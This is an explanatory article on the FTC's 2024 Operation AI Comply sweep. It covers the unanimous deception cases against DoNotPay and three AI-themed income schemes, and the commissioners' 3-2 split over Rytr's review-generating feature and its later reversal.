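# Operation AI Comply: why the FTC agreed on deceptive AI claims and split over Rytr

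## What was Operation AI Comply, and what law did it apply?

Operation AI Comply was a group of five law enforcement cases about artificial intelligence (AI) that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, announced on 25 September 2024. In its press release, the FTC (2024) said it was targeting businesses that used the hype around AI to attract customers and businesses that sold AI tools that others could use to deceive people.

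Four of the five cases concerned what sellers had told their own customers. DoNotPay had advertised its service as a "robot lawyer". Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine ran business opportunity schemes, which offer to set buyers up in business on the promise of earnings. All three offered online stores and claimed that AI would help them make money. Lawyers use the term "AI washing" for false or unproven claims that a product uses AI or that its AI can do something. In the fifth case, the FTC objected instead to a feature of Rytr's AI writing assistant that generated customer reviews.

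"Operation AI Comply" is a publicity label with no legal force. The FTC calls a batch of cases like this a sweep, but each case had its own defendants, filings and vote. The FTC had already sued one of the defendants, FBA Machine, on 3 June 2024, and included that suit in the September announcement. The announcement also cited earlier cases involving AI, including one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its stores.

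The FTC brought all five cases under laws that were not written for AI. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the release that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." The most important of these laws was Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Congress added that wording in 1938, and it doesn't refer to any industry or technology. Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and the FTC can charge either or both.

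### Five commissioners and a vote

The FTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. In September 2024 the commissioners were three Democrats (Khan, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya) and two Republicans (Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson). Ferguson, the newest commissioner, took office on 2 April 2024, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Conversation with FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson Hosted by Alden Abbott* (2024). Both Republicans were therefore in office before the FTC filed the earliest of the five cases.

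The agency's staff investigate and draft the charges, but only the commissioners can bring a case, by majority vote. They must have "reason to believe" that the company has violated the Act, and a proceeding must appear to be in the public interest. The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr states both conditions in its opening sentence. Reason to believe is a low bar. It is a judgement that a charge is worth bringing, made before anyone has tried the facts. The public interest condition gives commissioners a good deal of discretion, because they can believe a company broke the law and still consider the case a poor use of the agency's powers.

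The Democrats had three votes and never needed a Republican to bring a case, so Holyoak and Ferguson could have dissented from all five cases without changing the outcome. The unanimous votes are therefore more informative than they would be in an evenly divided body, where the two sides might have to trade votes.

### The two tests

The FTC Act does not define "deceptive". The FTC wrote its own test in a policy statement, which it attached to a 1984 decision and which a federal appeals court later cited with approval, as Fair (2019) notes in an outline of the law. The test has three elements:

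1. There is a representation, an omission or a practice.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it matters to their decision to buy or use the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that a claim injured anyone, and it does not always have to prove that the claim was false. A seller who makes a factual claim about a product must already have evidence, which lawyers call substantiation. Without it, the claim can be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. This is why the first count in the FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay covers claims that were false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time".

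Unfairness has a stricter footing, because here Congress wrote the test into the statute itself, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n) (also known as Section 5(n) of the Act). The provision takes the form of a limit on the agency. As the article *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes it, the FTC "shall have no authority" to declare a practice unfair unless the practice meets all three of these conditions:

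1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC adopted these three conditions in its policy statement on unfairness before Congress enacted them. In that statement, the FTC conceded that not every consumer injury is legally unfair.

Unfairness requires injury, or at least likely injury, while deception requires only that a practice be likely to mislead people about something they care about. The word "likely" lets the FTC act against an unfair practice before the harm arrives, but someone must then decide how likely the injury has to be, and on what evidence. The unfairness test also weighs benefits, so a practice that hurts some people may still be lawful if it does more good than harm. The deception test has no such step, so a seller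 can't defend a material falsehood by arguing that it was useful on balance.

### One product under both tests

For example, suppose a company sells a phone app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs. The company advertises that the AI is "as accurate as an expert", but it has never tested the app, which sometimes labels a poisonous mushroom as edible.

A deception case starts from the advertisement. The company made a claim about accuracy that a reasonable buyer would believe, and accuracy is surely the main reason to buy such an app. This is enough for a case, so the FTC does not need to find a customer who fell ill. It also does not need to test the app against experts, because the company had no evidence for the claim when it made it. The natural remedy is to require the company to stop making the claim or get evidence for it.

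An unfairness case starts with harm to people. Poisoning is plainly a substantial injury, though the FTC would have to show that the app causes it or is likely to. Users probably couldn't reasonably avoid it, since a beginner who could tell the mushrooms apart wouldn't need the app. The FTC would also have to weigh the poisonings against the app's benefits. Perhaps thousands of people use it to learn about fungi and never eat anything they find, and perhaps it is right far more often than the guidebook they would otherwise misread. If the FTC won, the resulting order could restrict the app itself or even ban its sale.

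If the company instead dropped its boast and warned every user, in large type, that the app is often wrong and that nobody should rely on it to decide whether to eat a mushroom, there would be no deception case. The unfairness case would be weaker, because a user who read the warning could avoid the harm, but it might not disappear entirely. A market trader could use the app to label baskets of mushrooms, and the shoppers would never see the warning.

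The trader's customers are in roughly the same position as the people the FTC wanted to protect in the Rytr case. Those people were shoppers, rather than Rytr's subscribers, who might read a false review that a subscriber had generated and posted. The FTC therefore needed a legal theory that connected Rytr to what its users did.

### A settlement with the agency, or a lawsuit

The FTC used two procedures in the sweep. It handled the DoNotPay and Rytr cases administratively, within the agency. In this procedure, staff draft a complaint and negotiate a consent order, a settlement that binds a company to FTC terms without a trial or an admission of liability. The commissioners then vote whether to accept it.

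The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Rytr shows how these settlements work. Rytr admitted the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction but neither admitted nor denied the other allegations. It gave up further procedural steps and its rights to written findings of fact and law and to challenge the order in court. The commissioners accepted the agreement provisionally and put the papers on the public record for 30 days of comment, after which they could withdraw or make the order final. A final order of this kind lasts at least 20 years, and a company that breaks it can face civil penalties for each violation.

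The FTC finalized both orders by the same votes as before. It approved Rytr's 3-2 in December 2024, after eight public comments. DoNotPay's followed 5-0 on 16 January 2025, after five comments (FTC, 2025).

The three business opportunity cases went to federal court instead, where the FTC is an ordinary plaintiff and a judge decides. The advantage is that a court can freeze a defendant's assets before the money disappears. The FTC filed its Ascend complaint under seal on 9 September 2024 and asked for an emergency order without telling the defendants. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California granted it four days later in *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc. et al* (2024). In all three suits, the court temporarily halted the business and put a receiver in charge of it.

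These suits also relied on two narrower laws. The Business Opportunity Rule requires sellers to give buyers a disclosure document at least seven days before they sign or pay, and to have written evidence for any earnings claim. The Consumer Review Fairness Act bars standard-form contracts that stop customers from posting honest reviews. The extra charges were useful because a 2021 Supreme Court decision stopped the FTC from getting money back for consumers under its general power to seek injunctions. It can still do so when a seller breaks a rule of this kind.

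### Why a consent order settles so little law

A consent order is good evidence of what a majority of commissioners believed when they voted, but it does little to show that they read the law correctly, because nobody argues the other side before a neutral judge and no court writes an opinion that later courts must follow or distinguish. By signing, Rytr gave up the chance to make the FTC prove its case before an administrative law judge and, if it lost, to eventually appeal to a federal court of appeals.

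A company may settle for reasons unrelated to the merits of the charges. Rytr's revenue was $3.8 million in the year to May 2023, and reviews were one of 43 kinds of text its service offered to write. Rytr may well have judged that giving up one feature would be cheaper than years of litigation.

The order could be reversed for the same reason. On 22 December 2025 the Commission, whose only members by then were Ferguson and a new Republican, Mark Meador, voted 2-0 to set it aside. They concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5. Rytr consented to the reversal too. The Commission had adopted the legal theory and then, after its membership changed, rejected it without a judge ever ruling on it.

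The federal suits did not reach a full trial either. Ecommerce Empire Builders and its owner agreed to a court order in May 2025, according to the FTC. The FTC (2025) filed a proposed settlement with Ascend's operators in June and announced one with the owner of FBA Machine in July. The lack of a trial matters less here than it does for Rytr, because a judge had at least looked at the evidence before halting each business, and the central charge, that a seller lied about how much money buyers would make, involves no new legal theory.

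### The five cases

The votes below, from the FTC's September release, were to file suit or, for DoNotPay and Rytr, to issue the complaint and accept the proposed settlement.

| Case | Claim or product at issue | Legal theory | Route | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | AI service could do the work of a human lawyer | Deception | Administrative consent order | 5-0 |
| Ascend Ecom | AI tools would help online stores earn thousands of dollars a month | Deception; unfairness; the two narrower laws | Federal suit, California, filed 9 September 2024 | 5-0 |
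| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Buyers could build an "AI-powered" store and make large profits | Deception; the two narrower laws | Federal suit, Pennsylvania, filed 18 September 2024 | 5-0 |
| FBA Machine | AI-powered software would help stores earn a guaranteed income | Deception; unfairness; the two narrower laws | Federal suit, New Jersey, filed 3 June 2024 | 5-0 |
| Rytr | AI tool that generated customer reviews | Means and instrumentalities; unfairness | Administrative consent order | 3-2 |

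"Means and instrumentalities" is the theory that a firm violates Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive consumers. Two of the unanimous cases included unfairness counts. The FTC (2024) charged Ascend with unfairness for threatening and intimidating customers who criticised it, and its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) against FBA Machine contains a similar count. Neither count was about AI, but Holyoak and Ferguson voted for both.

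All five cases in the sweep applied Section 5 of the FTC Act. The commissioners approved four of them without dissent but split along party lines on the Rytr case, with the two Republicans voting against it.

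## Why did commissioners of both parties back the deception cases?

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), wrote that the four unanimous cases "fit squarely within the FTC's enforcement tradition". The three business opportunity schemes clearly fit, since they promised income that almost nobody earned. DoNotPay is a better test of what the two parties agreed on, because the FTC challenged a claim about how well an AI system performs.

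### What DoNotPay told its customers

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a general subscription and $49.99 a month for a small business plan. In its complaint, the FTC quoted advertisements that called the service "the world's first robot lawyer", able to sue anyone at the press of a button. On other pages, DoNotPay promised an "ironclad" demand letter for a breach of contract, a cease-and-desist letter citing the most relevant state law on defamation, and contracts tailored to the customer's needs.

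The website also displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that described the robot lawyer's abilities as "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on High School Insider, a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own writing. The FTC didn't charge the quotation as a separate violation, but it is evidence of the overall impression the website gave, because a reader would have thought that a major newspaper had compared the service with real lawyers and found it about as good.

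According to the complaint, a DoNotPay customer who wanted to sue for assault could describe the incident only in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but it answered anything the customer typed with the same irrelevant reply about account settings. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning. The complaint also alleges that the service relied partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT and that none of its components had been trained on a comprehensive, current body of law. DoNotPay's employees allegedly had not tested the quality of most of the legal features, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so.

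DoNotPay said one feature checked a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, which might otherwise cost the owner $125,000 in legal fees. The customer only had to supply an email address. The FTC alleged that the tool did no such analysis, and that DoNotPay also advertised features subscribers could not use, including copyright protection and a customized residential lease.

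### Why missing evidence was enough

The complaint has two counts. In one, the FTC alleged that the claims about the website check and the missing features were false. The other covers the claim that the service operated like a human lawyer, and the FTC could bring that count without proving that the AI had given anyone bad advice.

DoNotPay plainly made a representation about its service. On its pages for individual features, the company said the service would apply the relevant law to the customer's situation and help them avoid legal complications. Those promises gave the slogan "robot lawyer" a definite meaning, so it was not the kind of vague boast that advertising law tolerates because no sensible person takes it literally.

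DoNotPay's own advertising also showed why the claim was material. The company warned customers against "iffy" templates, told them that drafting a contract takes legal knowledge, and said the obvious choice would be to hire a lawyer. It then offered its service as the cheaper alternative, so people who subscribed on this basis were paying for a substitute for a lawyer.

Under the law of substantiation, a company that advertises its service as equal to a lawyer also implies that it has good reason to believe this. DoNotPay, according to the complaint, had never tested whether its service was, so the FTC could argue that the claim was likely to mislead without having lawyers grade a sample of the company's letters. The judge in the Ascend case, at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, applied the same rule, under which a representation is likely to mislead if it is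 false or if the person making it "lacked a reasonable basis" for it. The DoNotPay complaint mentions subscribers who said the service had overlooked important legal issues or produced unusable documents. It identifies no customer who lost a case, but neither count requires proof that one did.

The substantiation rule is especially useful for AI products. A chatbot's answers vary with the question, so one letter, good or bad, proves little about the others. The FTC would need a large study to show that the service was generally worse than a lawyer. The rule makes the company that wants to make the claim pay for that study, and the FTC doesn't have to take a view on how good legal AI is or might become.

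### An order about advertising

The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests, studies or similar evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. The order sets no standard for how close to a lawyer's work the service would have to come.

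The order lets DoNotPay keep selling the same chatbot if it describes the chatbot honestly. Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice and an explanation of how the AI worked, while the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after release. Both also wanted limits on the data DoNotPay collects. The FTC (2025) declined all of these requests in its replies. It considered the duty to hold evidence sufficient and said the remedies were proportionate to the charges.

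A drawback of this restraint is that DoNotPay did not have to advise past subscribers to have a lawyer check contracts they might already have signed, though it did have to tell them that the FTC disputed its advertising.

### Two concurring statements

Both Republican commissioners explained their votes. Holyoak (2024) argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that consumers will benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies say about it. Holyoak saw the FTC's role as "eliminating deception from the market so that honest firms can compete". If buyers can't tell a tested product from an untested one, a company gains little by paying for tests. Holyoak added that the settlement was not an argument for using expensive lawyers, and hoped AI would make many services cheaper. Khan, the Democratic chair, joined this statement.

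In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that he was "happy to vote for this complaint" and warned that companies exploiting the hype around AI "should expect a knock on the door". He emphasized harm more than the charge required, writing that customers who relied on DoNotPay's documents could face ruinous consequences.

Ferguson also argued that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every other industry, not regulating "AI qua AI", or AI as such. Congress had not given the FTC that power, Ferguson wrote, and the agency should resist "panicked calls" to become the country's general AI regulator. A footnote cited Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, issued the same day.

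Ferguson also refused to endorse the California bar's claim that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence, noting that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. The FTC had recounted the dispute in its complaint. The bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. The company's chief executive promised in January 2022 to stop calling the service a robot lawyer, but the company carried on, and in June 2023 the bar sent it a cease-and-desist notice. Ferguson doubted that aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a weaker one.

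Holyoak was mainly concerned with buyers' trust and Ferguson with the limits of the agency's power. Khan joined only Holyoak's statement. But both Republicans could support the case for a similar reason. DoNotPay could have stayed within the law by testing its service or toning down its claims, and it didn't need the FTC's permission to sell an AI legal service.

### Three promises of easy income

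The other three defendants sold online stores or training in how to run one. The table lists the terms they offered, the losses the FTC alleged and the judgments they agreed to in 2025.

| Scheme | Price | Promise | Alleged loss | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend Ecom | Typically $30,000 to $80,000, plus stock | Five-figure monthly profit by the second year | At least $25 million | $25,000,000 |
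| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Nearly $2,000 for training; up to $35,000 for a store | $10,000 a month | About $9.8 million | $9,786,124 |
| FBA Machine | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Guaranteed income from a "7-figure business" | More than $15 million | $15,768,702 |

The Ascend complaint has the most detail on results. Salespeople showed prospective clients a calculator that projected more than $200,000 in profit after two years from a single Amazon store. They called the investment "risk free" because Ascend promised to buy back any store that had not earned back its price. The FTC examined the records of 74 clients with Amazon stores. About 19% had made no sales, and another 23% had less than $5,000 in gross sales. None of the 19 customers who gave statements to the court had made a profit.

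The FTC also alleged that after an Ascend customer posted a negative review, the customer's spouse received a picture of a severed head and details about their child. The judge found that the FTC was likely to win its unfairness count over such threats and its deception counts.

According to the FTC, the owner of Passive Scaling relaunched it as FBA Machine in 2023, when customers demanded refunds and sued. FBA Machine's sales agents called the investment "risk-free" and promised refunds that buyers did not get. Ecommerce Empire Builders told people to "skip the guesswork" and start a million-dollar business using AI, and the FTC alleged that it had no evidence for the income it advertised.

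All three settlements permanently ban the defendants from selling business opportunities. The FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) also bans Ascend's operators from selling business coaching. Ecommerce Empire Builders can still offer coaching if it makes no false or unsupported claims. The courts approved the orders between May and August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *New Jersey District Court issued ruling in lawsuit against FBA Machine* dates the FBA Machine order to 30 July. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California entered the last order, Ascend's, on 11 August.

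Customers will probably get back less than the judgments' full amounts. In each case the defendants had to hand over particular assets, and the order suspended the rest of the debt because they couldn't pay it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) required the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders to give up a rental property, four Rolex watches and the balances of various investment accounts. The suspension depends on the defendants' sworn financial statements, so if the FTC shows that a defendant hid an asset or misstated its value, the whole remaining sum becomes due immediately.

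### What the Business Opportunity Rule added

The Business Opportunity Rule let the FTC bring charges that didn't depend on how a reasonable consumer would read an advertisement. Under the rule, a seller must provide a document disclosing its identity, any earnings claims, its history of lawsuits, its refund policy and the contact details of earlier buyers. A seller who quotes an income figure must also state the number and percentage of earlier buyers who earned at least that much. Accurate figures would probably have undermined Ascend's sales pitch.

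The FTC alleged that Ascend never provided these documents. When customers asked for the names of existing clients, Ascend refused some and gave others a list of three to ten people. Most of the phone numbers were inactive, and some of the supposed clients were Ascend's own associates or employees. A customer sued Ascend in June 2023, and the FTC found no instance after that in which Ascend told a prospective buyer it had been sued.

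A breach of the rule is also a breach of Section 5, and it allowed the FTC to seek refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act. The Ascend judge cited Section 19 when freezing the defendants' assets.

### How little depended on AI

The three schemes could have run without AI, and two of them did at first. Ascend's operators began selling stores in 2021 and added AI to their pitch in about 2023. FBA Machine's marketing featured "AI-powered" pricing tools after its relaunch in 2023. AI does not appear in any of the nine counts against Ascend, which concern earnings claims, the buyback guarantee, threats to customers, breaches of the Business Opportunity Rule and contracts that restricted reviews.

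The Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders orders and the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* against FBA Machine each have one sub-clause on AI, which forbids the defendants to falsely claim that AI will increase profits or otherwise improve a product. Without that sub-clause, the bans and the broader prohibition on misrepresenting any important fact about a product would still apply.

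AI mattered more in the DoNotPay case because the company's main claim was about what its software could do. But the FTC would have asked for the same kind of evidence if DoNotPay had hired untrained people to write the letters and advertised those people as equal to lawyers.

### Why the agreement lasted

In all four cases, the FTC could rely on the defendant's own statements to people who then paid for what it had described. The commissioners could apply the ordinary deception test without deciding whether a company was responsible for what its users did with a product, or whether a useful tool was too dangerous to sell. The lifetime bans on the business opportunity sellers are much harsher than DoNotPay's order, but those defendants had little to sell apart from the promise of income.

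Republicans took over the FTC's leadership in January 2025, when Ferguson became chair. The commissioners then approved all three business opportunity settlements 3-0. When the FTC announced its settlement with Ecommerce Empire Builders, Christopher Mufarrige, the new head of its consumer protection bureau, said the agency "will shut down these schemes permanently". Meuti concluded in *One Year In, FTC's Operation AI Comply Continues Under New Administration* that the policy had "demonstrated its staying power".

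The new leadership chose to see these three fraud cases through, although it was willing to undo parts of Operation AI Comply that it rejected, as it did with the Rytr order that December. This suggests that it supported the cases, even though finishing a case already in court doesn't require much enthusiasm for the policy behind it.

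## Why did the commissioners split over Rytr?

The FTC majority charged that Rytr's review feature gave other people the means to deceive and was also unfair. The FTC didn't accuse Rytr of telling its own customers anything false. Holyoak and Ferguson rejected both charges.

### From "dog shampoo" to a finished review

Rytr offered 43 "use cases", including emails, blogs and story plots. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". Rytr had a limited free version and two paid plans, which were $9 a month for 100,000 characters of text and $29 a month for unlimited text. Every subscription covered all 43 uses.

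To generate a review, the user chose a language, a tone such as "critical" or "funny", a level of creativity and up to three versions, then filled in a name and a title. In an example from the FTC's complaint, a user typed "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the title. Rytr produced a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, though the user had typed nothing about shedding, coats or owning a dog. Another user typed only that they had called a nearby roofing company for an inspection, and Rytr produced a review by a self-described roofer who claimed to have used the company for over two years.

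Details like these could easily persuade someone to buy a shampoo or hire a roofer. The majority argued that the details would almost certainly be false for any user who posted them.

According to the FTC, Rytr's records also showed that 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 over 1,000, and 630 over 100. In December 2022, one subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, or about 1,260 a day. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A third generated hundreds for garage door repair companies in 13 named cities, and a fourth, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands for a business of the same name.

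The FTC did not allege that anyone had published a single one of these reviews. Both dissents relied heavily on this gap.

### Where the first charge came from

Count I accused Rytr of providing the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case involving the Winsted Hosiery Company, which sold retailers underwear with labels such as "Natural Wool", though some of it was only 10% wool. The company argued that the trade knew what the labels meant. Justice Brandeis wrote for the Court that shoppers were still misled, and that a company does wrong by supplying another with "the means of consummating a fraud". The labels were "literally false", so the retailers were passing on a false claim that the manufacturer itself had made.

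Courts later applied the idea to punchboards, which shops used to sell goods by lottery. A customer paid to push a slip of paper out of the board and won an item if the slip carried a lucky number. The FTC pursued the manufacturers, although the shopkeepers ran the games. In *Gay Games v. Federal Trade Commission*, Phillips (1953) ruled against a manufacturer that had admitted its boards had no use other than these lotteries.

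Another manufacturer argued that a shopkeeper could run its board as a quiz, since the slips also had questions printed on them. *Feitler v. Federal Trade Commission* (Bone, 1953) rejected this defence because there was no evidence that anyone had done so. In an earlier case, a maker of push cards, a similar device, objected that nobody had proved that anyone used its cards to sell goods to the public. *Jaffe v. Federal Trade Commission* (Evans, 1943) cited evidence about more than 5.5 million push cards in 1941 and held the maker liable.

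These two decisions help the majority more than the dissents acknowledge. In the quiz board case, a lawful use that existed only in theory was not a sufficient defense, and in the push card case, the court apparently accepted large numbers in place of proof of a particular sale. But witnesses in the quiz board case had testified that people gambled on the boards, and the FTC had no comparable evidence of how Rytr's subscribers used their reviews.

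The doctrine also covers products that are harmless in themselves. The Waltham Watch Company licensed its famous name to a seller of imported German clocks, who advertised them as the work of a "109-year firm", though that firm had nothing to do with them. Duffy (1963), in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, found that Waltham's officers had known about many complaints and done nothing until the FTC took action. But the opinion's broadly stated rule, that those who give others the means to mislead the public are "themselves guilty", does not mention knowledge.

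FTC commissioners disagreed about the doctrine in a settlement with Shell Oil. Shell had given makers of fuel additives promotional material with unsupported claims about acceleration, and the claims appeared in their advertising. Pitofsky, Anthony and Thompson (2000), in *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson*, held that the originator of a misleading claim is liable if it has "knowledge or reason to expect" that consumers may be deceived. Swindle (2000), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, countered that Shell could be liable only for its own misrepresentations. In his view, Shell's customers had made their own claims, and Shell had at most helped them. He added that a 1994 Supreme Court decision might prevent the FTC from suing companies merely for aiding and abetting.

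### Whose words were they?

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, cited Swindle and argued that Rytr had made no misrepresentation. Users chose the tone of a review, whether it would be favourable and whether to post it.

That is only partly convincing, because Rytr's software, not the user, came up with the shinier coat. Swindle accepted that a company can be liable for writing telemarketing scripts that others read out, and a finished review is closer to a script than to a blank sheet of paper. But a deceptive script is already false when its author hands it over, while Rytr's shampoo review would become a lie only if someone posted it without having had that experience.

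*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) divided the older cases into two groups. In one, the product was inherently deceptive or had no purpose except to help someone break the law. In the other, a supplier made false statements that others repeated to consumers. Ferguson put Rytr in neither group, though he admitted that the doctrine gets "less coherent the closer one looks", since courts have sometimes treated it as direct liability and sometimes as aiding and abetting.

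The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* also notes that the FTC usually brings this charge together with an allegation that somebody actually deceived consumers. Here, the firm would have expected the FTC to allege that users had posted fake reviews.

### Did the feature have an honest use?

The majority replied to Ferguson that the review feature had "no or de minimis" legitimate use, meaning none or a trivial amount. That would put it in the same group as the punchboards. Ferguson wrote that he "might agree" with the decision to bring the case if this were true. So the two sides disagreed largely about a fact, namely whether the feature had more than trivial legitimate use.

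Ferguson considered the majority's claim "entirely implausible". Writing a good review takes time, and a customer could use Rytr's text as a first draft, correct the mistakes and post something honest. Many products have both lawful and unlawful uses, and Ferguson gave pencils, typewriters and smartphones as examples. If the FTC could act whenever someone might use a product to deceive, it could act against the makers of all of these.

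Two consumer groups tried to supply the evidence that the majority had left out. Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that people bought the tool because it fabricated experiences. It wrote that consumers have no financial reason to pay for help with their own honest reviews, and that Rytr's marketing seemed to target companies, marketers and entrepreneurs. This is a fair point about the heaviest users but a weaker one about everyone else, because the feature was also available free, and subscribers who had paid for help with emails could use it at no extra cost.

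Consumer Reports (2024) argued that the form had little room for a customer's own experience, so an honest user would have to replace most of the invented details with real ones, which defeats the purpose of a draft. An archived page from Rytr's website described four steps for making a review, none of which was editing. However, the same page offered help with writing "candid" testimonials, which does not seem like an invitation to commit fraud.

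The usage figures are the best reply to Ferguson's pencil analogy. No one has enough experience with replica handbags and watches to write 39,200 honest reviews of them, and a business that generates thousands of reviews of itself is not a customer looking for help describing a purchase.

But the figures provide little evidence of how everyone else used the feature. The FTC did not state how many people had used it in total, so the 630 heavy users could be most of them or a tiny minority. Some of the 630 may not have been heavy users, either. Holyoak noted that the FTC didn't state in its complaint whether they took months or years to pass 100 reviews. If the FTC counted every version separately, a user who always asked for three versions would have passed 100 in 34 requests. Ferguson gave a plausible description of an honest user but had no evidence of one either.

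Ferguson also drew on copyright law. In the *Sony* case of 1984, the Supreme Court held that Betamax video recorders were lawful because they were capable of substantial lawful uses, even though owners could also copy television programmes illegally. In *Grokster*, in 2005, it held that the makers of file-sharing software could be liable because they had distributed it intending to promote infringement. On this reasoning, a company that sells a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it encourages the unlawful ones.

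The analogy is reasonable but not decisive. *Sony* protects a product that is merely capable of lawful use, but the quiz board case was decided under the FTC Act itself, and the court there wanted evidence that somebody had used the boards lawfully. The result also depends on what counts as the product. Rytr's whole service would easily pass the *Sony* test, but the majority had challenged only one of its 43 uses.

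### What did Rytr know?

Ferguson accepted that the FTC can sometimes act against a supplier whose product has both lawful and unlawful uses, provided the supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use it to break the law. Waltham's officers met this condition because they had seen the complaints. The FTC had recently accepted a similar limit in a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. After commenters warned that a means-and-instrumentalities provision would catch unwitting suppliers, the FTC dropped it and proposed a new version that required knowledge or reason to know.

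By the end of his argument, however, Ferguson had adopted a stricter standard, writing that the government must show that the defendant "knew" it was taking part in someone else's violation. The difference matters for Rytr because a company that noticed one account producing 1,260 reviews of replica goods a day would have good reason to suspect fraud but might not know what the customer did with the reviews.

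Consumer Reports argued that Rytr met either standard, actual knowledge or reason to know, because its records showed thousands of reviews for the same products and a match between a business and a customer's email address. The records don't establish actual knowledge, because they showed what people had generated, not what they had posted. They are stronger evidence of reason to know. But the majority never alleged that Rytr had either, or even that anyone at the company had looked at the records. When the FTC cancelled the order in 2025, it called the usage figures the "closest" the complaint came to alleging knowledge.

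### The unfairness charge

Count II was that Rytr's conduct was unfair, which required the majority to satisfy all three parts of the statutory test.

The first is substantial injury, actual or likely. The majority argued that a glut of fake reviews would lead shoppers to waste money on poor products and would take sales from honest businesses. Holyoak replied that unfairness requires "proof—not speculation—of harm", and that the FTC had assumed users posted their drafts unchanged. She questioned why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it intended users to do that. But three versions would be just as useful to someone who wanted to post three fake reviews.

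Holyoak's demand for proof also seems too strict. Likely injury is enough, as Consumer Reports pointed out, and the commissioners needed only reason to believe that Rytr had broken the law. In a footnote, Holyoak conceded that some of the bulk reviews "seem likely to have been fake if used". Somebody who generates tens of thousands of reviews probably means to use some of them. The figures therefore make it likely that fake reviews reached the public, but they can't show how many did or whether anybody lost money as a result.

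Consumer Reports also argued that companies must guard against foreseeable misuse of their products. It cited QChex, a service that let customers create cheques on any bank account without verifying that they controlled the account. The FTC successfully sued QChex for failing to take reasonable precautions. QChex posed a more direct risk than Rytr, because a fraudulent cheque takes money from someone's account. Consumer Reports also thought QChex should have responded to complaints of fraud, but the FTC mentioned no complaints about Rytr.

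The second part of the test is whether consumers could reasonably avoid the injury. The majority said they could not, because the reviews looked authentic. This is the majority's strongest point, since someone reading a review about a dog's shinier coat cannot tell whether the dog exists. Holyoak quoted this part of the test but never answered the argument, and Ferguson left the unfairness charge to Holyoak. The argument could not sustain the charge on its own, though, because the majority needed to meet all three parts.

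On the third part, the balance of benefits and harm, the majority saw "no legitimate benefits" in a service that generated unlimited false reviews. Holyoak thought this ignored the obvious benefit of saving time. She also argued that a drafting aid might encourage people to post reviews they would otherwise never write, which would help other shoppers and honest businesses. Even the invented details could be useful, in her view, because someone reading the shampoo draft might remember that their dog had actually been shedding more and change the review to warn others.

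This could happen, but only if a user spots the false detail and reverses it, and Holyoak had no more evidence of such users than the majority had of published fakes. She also counted the convenience of unlimited text across more than 40 tools as a benefit, but Rytr could offer that without the review feature, so it is a weak reason to keep the feature.

### Would other AI tools be next?

The dissenters worried about the case's effects beyond Rytr. Holyoak warned that companies study settlements and change their behaviour to avoid becoming the next target. Ferguson called the case a premature move into AI regulation that might strangle the technology "in its cradle". He also saw a threat to free speech, arguing that the same theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because somebody might write a fake review with it.

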